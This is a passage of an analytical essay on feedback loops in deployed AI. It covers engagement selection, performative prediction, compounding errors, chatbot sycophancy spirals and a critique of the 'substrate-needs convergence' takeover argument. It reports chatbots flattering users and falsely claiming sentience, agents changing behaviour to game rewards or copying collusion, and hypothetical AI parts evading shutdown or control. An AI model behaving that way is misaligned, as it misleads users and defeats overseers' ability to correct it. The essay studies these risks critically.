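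The selection pressure continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more regular outer loop that Meta used for the chatbot characters in its social apps. Meta went through 15 generations of the model with the stated goal of increasing engagement. It collected conversations, trained models to predict which replies people would find engaging, trained the chatbot using those predictions, and compared new versions with a baseline in seven-day trials. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on the measure of depth.

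A seven-day trial gives a version credit for what its users do on day seven, including anything they do because of how it influenced them on day one. But the main training signal came from trained annotators, and the model also got much better at following instructions, so people may simply have been using a better product. The report doesn't measure whether users' preferences changed. Eight public releases also give an outer loop far fewer chances to select than it had in the unit tests.

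Chat logs offer some evidence of what an engagement score might reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were going to talk for hours anyway may be the ones who get such messages. An engagement score doesn't distinguish between messages that prolong a conversation and messages that merely occur in long ones.

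### Flattery without the incentive

Newer work from Meta casts doubt on the idea that users have trained every flattering chatbot to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at three large sets of human judgements between pairs of replies. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common outcome in all three.

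Much of that preference was also reasonable, since people like a model to agree with them when they're right. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and slightly negative in another. So whether human ratings reward flattery depends heavily on who gives them and what the developer asks for.

Automated judges can add their own incentive to agree with users. When the researchers trained a small model against grading rules that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained against rules that played those values down. They had picked these values because they were likely to cause this. Values picked at random sometimes raised the rate of wrongful agreement and sometimes lowered it.

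The largest effect required no further training. Across 14 existing models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier training may have made the models susceptible, but a company could see its assistant grow more flattering after adding a memory feature and wrongly blame the ratings. A good way to distinguish the effect of the ratings from that of the memory feature is Han and colleagues' method of training versions that differ only in the weight on the suspect signal and checking whether the behaviour changes with that weight.

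### Selection above a myopic learner

OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o problem by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, similarly criticises ratings from single sessions. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) want developers to look at long-term effects on people's skills, relationships and sense of agency, which a rating given in the moment can't capture.

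They have a point, but the remedy pulls against myopic training. A score that arrives a year later includes every change the system made to the user during that year. If the score is the user's own satisfaction, one way to raise it is to produce a user who is easier to satisfy. Measuring long-term effects in order to catch harm is much less risky than paying the model for them. (Some designs keep the learner myopic and leave the foresight to an overseer who approves each step.)

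The same problem applies to a one-shot AI, even though the finished program never gets a later input. Suppose developers want a program that outputs one business plan and stops. They train 200 candidates, rewarding each only for how good its plan looks on the day. Then they run every plan in a simulated economy for a year and keep the candidate whose company ends up richest. This selection favours whatever works over a year, which may include plans that mislead customers or capture the regulator. Training each candidate myopically is therefore not enough if the developers then choose between candidates based on later results.

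Shortening the outer loop's measurements won't necessarily fix this, because of the correlation mechanism. Suppose a company scores two chatbots on a single day's ratings, but each has spent the previous month with its own group of users. The scores then reflect how each chatbot affected its users over that month. A fairer comparison would give both chatbots new users.

A sensible change can easily reveal an incentive, as the support assistant shows. Its two versions share a help page, so a line about five-day waits lowers expectations for both versions' customers and gives neither version an advantage. The shared page works rather like context swapping, but it also makes the versions harder to compare, so a careful analyst might well give each its own page. The version that lowers expectations then gets all of the benefit, and the six-week comparison can select for it.

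A reviewer should therefore ask about every choice that people or programs make above the learner: the learning rate, the checkpoint, the reward signal, and the version that ships. For each choice, they need to know which result decided it, when that result was measured, and whether the candidate had already influenced the people or data behind it. They can also run the whole training pipeline, including the outer loop, on the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent cooperates, the pipeline can reveal this kind of incentive. A pass is weaker evidence, and it no longer applies once anyone changes how the pipeline selects.

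## Estimating drift when outputs shape later inputs

A system can drift even if changing its inputs would never raise its score. The support assistant's wrong advice about cookies got into its weights because the company retrained it on conversations containing it. Loops like this can settle, swing back and forth or grow unchecked, depending mostly on how strongly the world responds to the system's outputs. A reviewer can often measure that response.

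### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Suppose a website publishes a price guide for a trading card. Before the guide existed, the card sold for £10 on average. Buyers now read the guide, and every pound in the published price, θ, adds *a* pounds to what they pay. The average sale price is therefore

10 + aθ

Each month the website retrains the guide by setting θ to the last average it observed. The first published price is £10, based on sales from before the guide existed.

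| Published price | a = 0.5 | a = 1.2 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one retraining | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| After two | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| After three | 18.75 | 53.68 | 0 |
| In the long run | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit | Keeps alternating |

A negative *a* makes more sense for a traffic forecast. If the forecast is a ten-minute delay, drivers go another way and the road clears, so the next forecast is no delay and they all come back.

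If the website trained the guide once and froze it at £10, the guide wouldn't drift, but it would be wrong every month by £5 with a = 0.5 or by £12 with a = 1.2. Retraining once cuts the £5 error to £2.50 but raises the £12 error to £14.40. Retraining every month therefore corrects the guide when a = 0.5 but inflates a bubble when a = 1.2.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem a general form. In its example, a bank rates an applicant as risky and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper's central object is the *distribution map* D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

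A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it causes itself, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a data point z. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would cause:

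θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

In the price guide, a stable price satisfies θ = 10 + aθ, so it equals 10/(1 − a), or £20 when a = 0.5. When a = 1.2, the formula gives −£50, which isn't a possible price. Retraining also moves the published price further from −£50, with the gap growing from £60 to £72 and then to £86.40.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

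εβ/γ < 1

The *sensitivity* ε is the most the data can move per unit change in the parameters. The *smoothness* β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the loss has, so when γ is high, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. Retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. With squared error, β and γ both equal 2. In the price guide, ε is the absolute value of *a*, so the condition is that *a* lies between −1 and 1.

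Under the proof's assumptions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If any assumption fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if the loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex, the model can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how little the model affects the data.

Drift can be large even when it converges. With *a* = 0.9, the guide's price converges to £100, ten times the original, and takes 43 monthly retrainings to get within a pound of that. A reviewer can estimate the limit from the first three published prices. These are £10, £19 and £27.10, so the changes are £9 and £8.10, and dividing the second change by the first gives *a*. The remaining drift is the last change times *a*/(1 − *a*), or £72.90, and adding that to £27.10 gives £100.

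This estimate assumes that nothing else is moving the price. If trading cards are becoming fashionable anyway, the ratio reflects both that trend and the feedback. A safer method is to show different prices to randomly chosen groups of buyers who don't trade with each other, and compare what they pay.

### Why a stable model may not be the best one

In the price guide, the stable prediction is also the optimal one, but this is not always true. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the prediction itself adds to the bias. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time without any prediction, and each percentage point the prediction is above 50% adds a tenth of a point to the chance of heads. The stable prediction is about 72.2%, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. The optimal prediction is 75%, although the coin then lands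 heads only 72.5% of the time. Predicting 75% gives a slightly lower squared error because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Plain retraining searches for the stable point, since each round treats the current data as fixed. A method that searches for the performative optimum is rewarded for making the world more predictable, which is the incentive to cause shift that the prisoner's dilemma tests are designed to detect. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, so the points are close together when feedback is weak.

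*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a developer can check that a model is stable just by deploying it and retraining, but to check that it is optimal, they have to know how the world would respond to every other model.

### Responses that jump, and people who remember

The convergence theorem assumes that the data change gradually with the model. Institutions often break this assumption by acting on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in the model can greatly change a student's chance of graduating.

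In an extreme version of this, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the search becomes PPAD-hard just past the threshold εβ/γ = 1, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems.

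Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by changing the procedure. The developer retrains on all past data, not only the latest, and picks at random among the resulting models. They prove that this random mixture approaches stability however the world responds, if the loss is suitably curved and the parameters are bounded. Stability here means that, on average, no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture caused.

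They say this helps to explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, but I would read "prevent" narrowly. If the price guide has a = 1.2 and cannot list prices above £100, retraining on all past data gives 10, 16, 20.4 and 23.9, and takes nearly 160 rounds to reach the cap instead of six. Once the guide lists the card at £100, the card sells for £130. The guide is then stable because no permitted price is closer to £130, but it is still £30 too low.

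The original theorem also requires the loss to be convex in the model's weights, which isn't true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead requires convexity in the model's predictions, which squared error satisfies, but it needs a stricter assumption about how smoothly the data respond to the model. The theory therefore covers some neural networks, but nobody can calculate εβ/γ for a commercial language model, so for those systems it is more useful as a guide to what to measure.

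The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that the data depend only on the current model and not on any deployed before it. Suppose instead that buyers close only half the gap to the eventual price each month. With a = 0.5 and the guide frozen at £10, the card sells for £12.50, then £13.75, then £14.38, on its way to £15. The frozen guide doesn't drift, but its error grows for months, so a test in the first week would understate that error.

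### Small errors that add up within a run

Drift can also happen during a single run, with no retraining. An *imitator*, for example, is a system that learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. These demonstrations cover the situations that the expert gets into. One mistake can put the imitator in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound for this drift. Let ε now be the imitator's average error rate per step in situations the expert encounters, let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step add at most 1 to the total loss. The imitator's total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to εT².

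With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, compared with 0.001 for a single step. In the worst case, all the errors come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of error on the first step and none afterwards, and if a first-step error ruins all 100 steps, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly, the expected loss is about 5, because an error ruins half the run on average. If the imitator recovers immediately after each error, the expected loss is εT, or 0.1.

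The factor of a hundred between 10 and 0.1 therefore comes entirely from the inability to recover. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with what they would have done, and the imitator trains on those labels too. Its loss is then of order uεT, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the imitator's own situations. If a mistake adds at most three steps to the loss, that comes to 0.3. DAgger adds a feedback loop to training, so a design that forbids all feedback can't use it.

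Even without an expert on call, quadratic growth isn't inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses plain imitation with the logarithmic loss that language models usually train on, and finds that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This holds as long as the total reward for the task stays within a fixed range and the imitator's class of models can represent the expert and isn't too complex. So εT² describes what can happen, and a reviewer shouldn't use it as a forecast.

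Errors can compound in one-shot designs too. A language model that outputs a million lines of code as its single action writes them a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before. The model gets no observations from the world, but an early mistake can still spoil everything that follows. A reviewer therefore can't predict the quality of the whole output from the error rate per fragment alone.

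### Counting one's own outputs as evidence

A model can also go wrong by rereading what it wrote, even if its first guess was reasonable. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats that paper's minimal example, in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog.

Suppose a model learns from the records of a helper who peeks before naming which of two boxes holds a prize, and who is right 90% of the time. The model then has to do the helper's job but can't peek, so it names a box at random, say box 1. The chance that the prize is there is 50%. But in the records the prize was in the named box 90% of the time, so a model that treats its own statement like one of the helper's puts the chance at 90%.

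Given what it now predicts, its second statement names box 1 again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two agreeing statements from a real helper would make the odds 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and a third would raise that to 99.9%. The chance for box 1 is still 50%, because nobody has opened a box.

The helper's words were evidence about the prize only because the helper had peeked. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, meaning choices the model made itself, which carry no information about what was already true. The model then stays at 50% until it opens a box, and learns from what it finds. A model that has learned only to continue text has no built-in reason to distinguish its own actions from observations. To teach it this distinction, Ortega and colleagues have a teacher show what the right action would have been, much as in DAgger, while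 the model learns to predict observations from what really happened.

A model's own outputs can't mislead it in this way if the people who wrote its training data knew nothing relevant that it doesn't. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical domains won't suffer significantly from this problem. I worry more about a coding agent that guesses at a cause and writes "the crash comes from a database timeout" in its log. In the training data, the engineers who wrote lines like that had often checked. Recording who wrote each line and whether anyone verified it gives the next session a chance of telling a finding from a guess.

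### Agents that learn from their own record

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents abandon trained behaviour as they gather experience. (This is a different group from the Meta researchers who trained a chatbot on heart emojis.) The agents' weights stayed fixed, and only the prompt's record of their earlier decisions and rewards changed.

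The first paradigm, self-interested exploration, used maths problems. Writing code subtracted 0.7 units from an agent's reward, while reasoning unaided subtracted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem added 1.2, so an agent that solved it without code netted 1.0 instead of 0.5. The agents solved up to five easy problems and then faced one of 157 hard ones, where code often helps.

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, two versions of it that they had trained to use code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They trained one version on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) and the other with rewards for correct answers and for using code (GRPO).

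| Model | Used code on hard problems, with no history | After five rounds | Accuracy, with no history | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The GRPO version went from using code on about 90 of the 157 problems to using it on 27, a drop too large to be noise. The evidence that the trained versions end up less accurate than the untrained one is weaker, because the DPO version solved only two fewer problems than the untrained version and the GRPO version eight fewer.

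It is also unclear whether the agents were misbehaving. They were told to maximise reward, and on easy problems they had correctly learned that code wasn't worth the fee. In the main description of the experiment, the reward for a hard problem is 5.0, so using code increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. But in the sample prompt, which contains a hard problem, the reward for any correct answer is 1.2, which raises that threshold to about 42 points. A useful control would have been an equally long history of hard problems on which using code had increased the reward, to show whether the rewards or just the longer prompt changed the behaviour.

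The second paradigm, imitative strategy diffusion, put eight agents in a group where each could see what the others had done. In the coordination game, agents based on Qwen3-8B chose over three rounds whether to "collude". If enough of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, the colluders lost 20%. When success needed four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% of those trained with DPO and 35.7% of those trained with GRPO.

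The outcome depended on how many colluders success required. When it took two or four, early successes drew in more agents. In one run with the GRPO version, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell to almost nothing. As with the price guide, the same loop can strengthen a behaviour or suppress it.

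But the prompt gave the agents the option to invest in a "shared public pool", with no mention of collusion, and a successful investment made everyone richer, including those who had kept their money. The result is therefore poor evidence that agents spread wrongdoing, though it is good evidence that they copy what has worked for others.

A bargaining game gave a different result. Eight agents negotiated a number, such as a noise limit, over six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. An agent broke its role if its proposal didn't move the number in its assigned direction. Such breaches became more common for GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B, but stayed consistently low for the DPO-trained version. Han, Xiong and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods offer only limited protection, but their own bargaining test is a counterexample.

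I think the maths experiment is moderate evidence that a record of easy successes can override a trained habit within a few rounds. It used real models, but they were small and the task was narrow. The weights never changed, so clearing the history should bring the habit back.

### "Agent Drift" and its simulated agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much worse figures. Drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people have to intervene about three times as often. Three countermeasures together cut the drift by 81.5%.

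All 847 workflows behind these figures are simulated. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and took the correct answers from the simulation's own parameters. How fast the agents deteriorate therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the small p-values mean only that the simulation ran enough times to produce a clear difference. Some of the comparison is also circular. Rath sorts systems into drifted and stable using an index that includes human interventions and agreement between agents, then reports that the drifted ones have more interventions and more conflicts.

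So the study provides no evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift. Its list of things to monitor could still be useful. Rath takes an agent's first 20 interactions as a baseline and compares it with later windows of 50 interactions, using measures such as which tools the agent calls, in what order, and how long its answers are. A team could do this with real logs, but it would have to check that the tasks hadn't changed over the same period.

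### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the user can drift even if the chatbot doesn't. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen. A simulated user starts 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one.

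With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making one up if necessary. Otherwise, it truthfully gives one of the two reports at random. The user assumes the chatbot is always impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Each report against the truth multiplies her odds of the false view by 1.5, so she becomes more than 99% sure of a falsehood once she has received twelve more reports against the truth than for it. At the start, flattering replies push her equally often in both directions. But once she is 90% convinced of the false view, she voices it nine times out of ten, so nine out of ten flattering replies push her further towards it, even though the chatbot never has the goal of convincing her of anything.

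Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. An impartial chatbot almost never led the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood. Flattery in 10% of replies raised the rate significantly, and a chatbot that always flattered led the user to that confidence in half of all conversations. To separate the effect of the loop from the effect of false information, they also ran a chatbot that made up random claims without regard to the user's opinion. It misled fewer users at every value of π above zero.

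Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still mislead by choosing which facts to report. A fact picked at random points the wrong way 40% of the time, but with two facts to choose from, at least one points the wrong way 64% of the time.

Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them, and estimated how much from its replies, did far better. Flattery still raised their rate significantly when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but they could detect heavier flattery. The title's term "ideal Bayesians" doesn't quite fit the first kind of user, who reasons perfectly from a false belief about the chatbot. If an informed user starts at 50% and her assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to at most 1 in 99. That chance is small for one person, but a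 rate near that limit would affect millions of people if a product had hundreds of millions of users.

The simulations are strong evidence that a loop of this kind can mislead a careful reasoner, but they don't show how often this happens to people. Chandra and colleagues used no human data, and their simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult. They cite almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling that the Human Line Project has collected. In two well-documented cases, the users came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them and carried on anyway. But cases that a campaign collects can't show how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it.

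In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) uses the model as a starting point for a broader claim. Yao argues that a chatbot infers what a user needs from the whole conversation, including its own replies, which contain its earlier inferences. Over time, the current message constrains the chatbot less and less. In Yao's example, a tired user keeps refusing to finish a report, and the chatbot treats each refusal as a reason to look for a better way to persuade them.

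The mechanism is plausible and resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. But Yao reports no experiment, and Chandra and colleagues' simulation supports the account less than Yao suggests. Yao treats the drift in that simulation as the minimum that remains under ideal conditions. In the simulation, though, the user's belief drifts while the chatbot's rule stays the same, and there is almost no drift when π is zero. Yao's claim that the chatbot's replies drift away from the current message still needs to be tested.

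Such a test takes little effort. A reviewer can save a set of requests and answers from launch week, then later send the same requests to the current system twice, once with its accumulated history and files and once with both reset to their launch state. If only the run with the history differs from the launch answers, the drift is in the history or the files, and clearing them will remove it. If the reset run differs too, the drift is most likely in the weights. Each request needs many repetitions, because language models often answer the same question differently. Neither run can detect a change in the users, which has to be measured by comparing them with people who haven't been using the system.

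## Judging the argument that selection defeats alignment

In the loops described so far, a company selected the chatbot that sold more, or a training program selected its best learners to copy. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that selection would also happen with nobody in charge, among the parts of any AI that maintains itself, and that it would eventually wipe out humanity whatever goals the AI started with. This argument, called *substrate-needs convergence*, is the one Remmelt Ellen relied on in the exchange with Leake. (A substrate is the physical material that a system runs on.) If Landry and Ellen are right, a one-shot AI can't solve the problem by designing a perfect successor, because the successor won't stay perfect.

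The series page *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the claim to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Such an AI would have to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories needed to make its replacement parts. No such AI exists, so the argument doesn't apply to the support assistant or to anything else a company can deploy today.

### The steps of the argument

Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, gives a short version, and Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out a longer one in nine steps. Together they come to roughly this:

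1. A self-maintaining AI is a changing population of parts. Parts wear out, so the AI makes replacements, and it also keeps learning new code and copying it onto hardware.
2. The parts have varied side effects that nobody planned. A flipped bit can cause one, but so can newly learned code, or a new connection between old parts.
3. Some side effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or be copied more. Those parts become more common, so the population retains the effects.
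4. No controller, including the AI itself, can track and correct all such effects.
5. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies.
6. So, as the effects build up, conditions on Earth move outside the range in which humans can live.

Hardly anyone disputes that parts wear out or that machines have unplanned side effects, since engineers can observe both in existing hardware. The claim that machines and living things need different conditions is also empirical, and it is true of manufacturing. Petillo points out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But a finished chip works well in a room full of people, and chip factories keep their furnaces and gases indoors. Different needs lead to a dead planet only if the machinery also expands without limit. Petillo thinks sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off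 limits forever.

Retention requires a side effect to be *heritable*, meaning that copies of the part have it too. Short versions of the argument pass over this condition quickly. Suppose a robot arm has a quirk that makes it last longer. If the factory builds every arm from one master drawing, the quirk disappears when that arm breaks. Long-lasting arms will be slightly overrepresented among those in use, but nothing accumulates from one generation to the next. Learned code is a better candidate for selection, because an AI that copies a useful program to a thousand machines also copies the program's quirks.

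The argument depends mostly on the claim that no controller can keep up, which its defenders have argued only informally in these posts. Petillo states the claim very strongly, saying that an AI would need strictly more control than any system of any type could have. He says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post. Commenters on both sides agreed that this was the crux. When one of them asked for a link to the proof, a defender replied at length that the reasoning was unfamiliar and took patience to follow, but didn't link to a proof. That may be true, but until other people can check a proof, the claim is a conjecture. A lay summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, nevertheless calls long-term alignment from outside "strictly impossible".

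### Selection from outside, planning from inside

Substrate-needs convergence is easy to confuse with *instrumental convergence*, the better-known idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess could both work out that more computers would help. This tendency comes from the AI's own planning, so a designer could hope to prevent it by giving the AI goals that rule out harmful means.

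Selection requires no planning. A scheduling program might, through a quirk, book slightly more maintenance for the servers it runs on, which then fail less often. If the AI copies software from its most reliable servers to new ones, the quirk spreads, and maintenance shifts away from everything else. Reading all of the AI's plans would not reveal this shift, because no part of the system was aiming for it. In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo describes the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence in which the AI comes to act as if it valued its own growth, and this implicit value eventually overrides the goals its designers gave it.

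Ellen's example from nature is toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that infects rats and removes their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite infects the cat. A few cells can therefore steer an animal far more capable than they are. Ellen also points out that the comparison is flawed, because a variant inside an AI need not harm the rest of the machinery. It could even help the machinery to spread, in which case resisting it would not benefit the machinery. The controls that people had imposed on the machinery would then be the burden on it.

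Experiments with self-copying programs suggest that both outcomes are possible. In *Tierra*, an early artificial-life system, programs sharing a computer's memory evolved into parasites that nobody designed. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports that self-replicating programs developed and kept non-destructive strategies, even when they had to get energy by solving tasks together. So selection without a controller doesn't always favour destruction. But those programs avoided destroying each other, and people would not belong to the cooperating population.

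### Replacing selection with deliberate choice

In the most direct reply in the 2023 comment thread, Leake argued that an aligned AI with no serious rivals would notice that selection could push it towards harming people. It wouldn't want that, so it would make sure that conditions on Earth depended on its deliberate decisions and not on selection effects. Ellen answered that this assumes the AI can control its own effects that well, which is the point in dispute.

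Ellen is right about that, but the objection applies in both directions. An AI that "stays aligned" has enough control by definition, just as an AI that no controller can keep up with has too little, so neither description shows which kind is possible. The burden of proof depends on the question. Anyone who wants to build an AI that stays aligned should have to show that it would stay safe, but someone who says that no such AI could ever exist has to rule out every design, since Leake needs only one that works.

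A commenter on Ellen's later post listed several options for the AI. It could move to a biological substrate. It could run many copies of itself that check each other's software and switch off any corrupted copy. It could put most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. If all else failed, it could shut itself down.

Ellen's answers vary in strength. Ellen replied that a system built on a biological substrate would no longer be artificial, so the argument wouldn't cover it, and that it would lack the general capacities the commenter imagined. The first point saves the argument by narrowing it, so a biological substrate would still be a way around the problem if the second point is wrong. Ellen answered the suggestion of copies that check each other by saying that methods for correcting flipped bits don't extend to vaguer errors, such as a neural network's false beliefs. Ellen said the commenter's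 suggestion about empty planets assumed its conclusion, since a system that reliably stays away from people is already under control.

Petillo gives the better answer on shutdown, which is that it depends on timing. An AI still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators to stop. If it had already spread around the world, some of its parts might be harder to switch off than others. An attempted shutdown would remove the others and leave those parts running, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria.

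Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". A later comment on Petillo's post separates two meanings. In the weaker one, the machinery pursues goals that people specified, in the settings where it operates. In the stronger one, it meets every need of humans and their descendants, in every setting that either might encounter. According to the comment, Landry seems to accept that designers could build in the weaker kind at the start but thinks the stronger kind is physically impossible. Leake's reply requires something in between, an AI that detects and stops any process on course to make the planet uninhabitable, which is far less than meeting every human need.

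Petillo doubts that even this would be manageable, because small errors in the AI's model of the world could grow. He contrasts a gas, in which the atoms' random movements average out, with three bodies orbiting each other, where even a tiny measurement error eventually ruins the forecast. He expects a world-spanning AI to face the second kind of problem. In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, he adds that such an AI would have to influence its own machinery through nudges, since it couldn't command every part directly.

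Critics reply that even chaotic systems vary within limits. Nobody can forecast next month's weather, but engineers build houses that withstand nearly all of it. Control also doesn't always require prediction, as the thermostat shows. The three-body comparison therefore shows that an AI couldn't plan everything in advance, but not that it couldn't correct problems as they appeared.

Petillo also considers whether the argument proves too much. People cause side effects they can't foresee, and groups that grow tend to displace groups that don't, so by the same reasoning selection should doom humanity even without AI. He answers in *Lenses of Control* that people depend on the biosphere, which gives them a constant reason to pull back, whereas an AI made of silicon would have no such reason. The difference is real, but by relying on it Petillo concedes that a counterforce can hold selection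 in check for a long time, and an AI's goals might provide one if its control system were good enough.

### A harmful variant with a 1% advantage

Words like "inevitable" and "robust" obscure a question about rates. A simple calculation makes that question clearer, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any real system.

Suppose that one part in a million carries a harmful variant, and that in each generation of parts the variant gets copied 1% more than the ordinary version. The odds, meaning the number of variant parts per ordinary part, then grow by 1% a generation:

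odds after n generations = 0.000001 × 1.01^n

The variant reaches even odds, or half the population, when 1.01^n equals a million. That takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. It would be easy to miss for the first half of that time, because after 700 generations it is only about one part in a thousand of the population.

Suppose the AI inspects its parts and deletes a fraction c of the variant in each generation. The odds are then multiplied by 1.01 × (1 − c) each generation, so the variant's share shrinks if c is more than about 0.0099, or just under 1%.

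| Share of the variant deleted per generation | What happens to its odds |
|---|---|
| None | Even after about 1,390 generations |
| 0.5% | Even after about 2,800 generations |
| 1% | Halve every 6,900 generations or so |
| 2% | Halve every 68 generations |
| 50% | Halve roughly every generation |

Errors can keep appearing without building up. Suppose one ordinary part in a million turns into the variant each generation. Deleting 2% of the variant each generation then holds it at about one part in 10,000, and deleting half holds it at about two in a million. One of Petillo's commenters likewise said that some error is nearly inevitable but that small errors don't have to compound.

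A defender of the argument replied with the example of Boeing, where a door came off an aircraft in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier disasters. The example shows that careful organisations still miss things. But a missing bolt doesn't copy itself, and after one door fails, inspectors can check the others. To support substrate-needs convergence, an example would have to show a fault that spreads faster than people can remove it.

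### Variants that the checks miss

Ellen has a stronger point about detection. Checks remove the variants they can detect, so the variants that spread are the ones they can't. Suppose the AI's checks catch all but a thousandth of the harmful variants, leaving one part in a billion with a kind that no check recognises. If that kind has the same 1% advantage, it makes up half the population after about 2,080 generations. Checks that miss one variant in a thousand therefore delay this by only about 690 generations.

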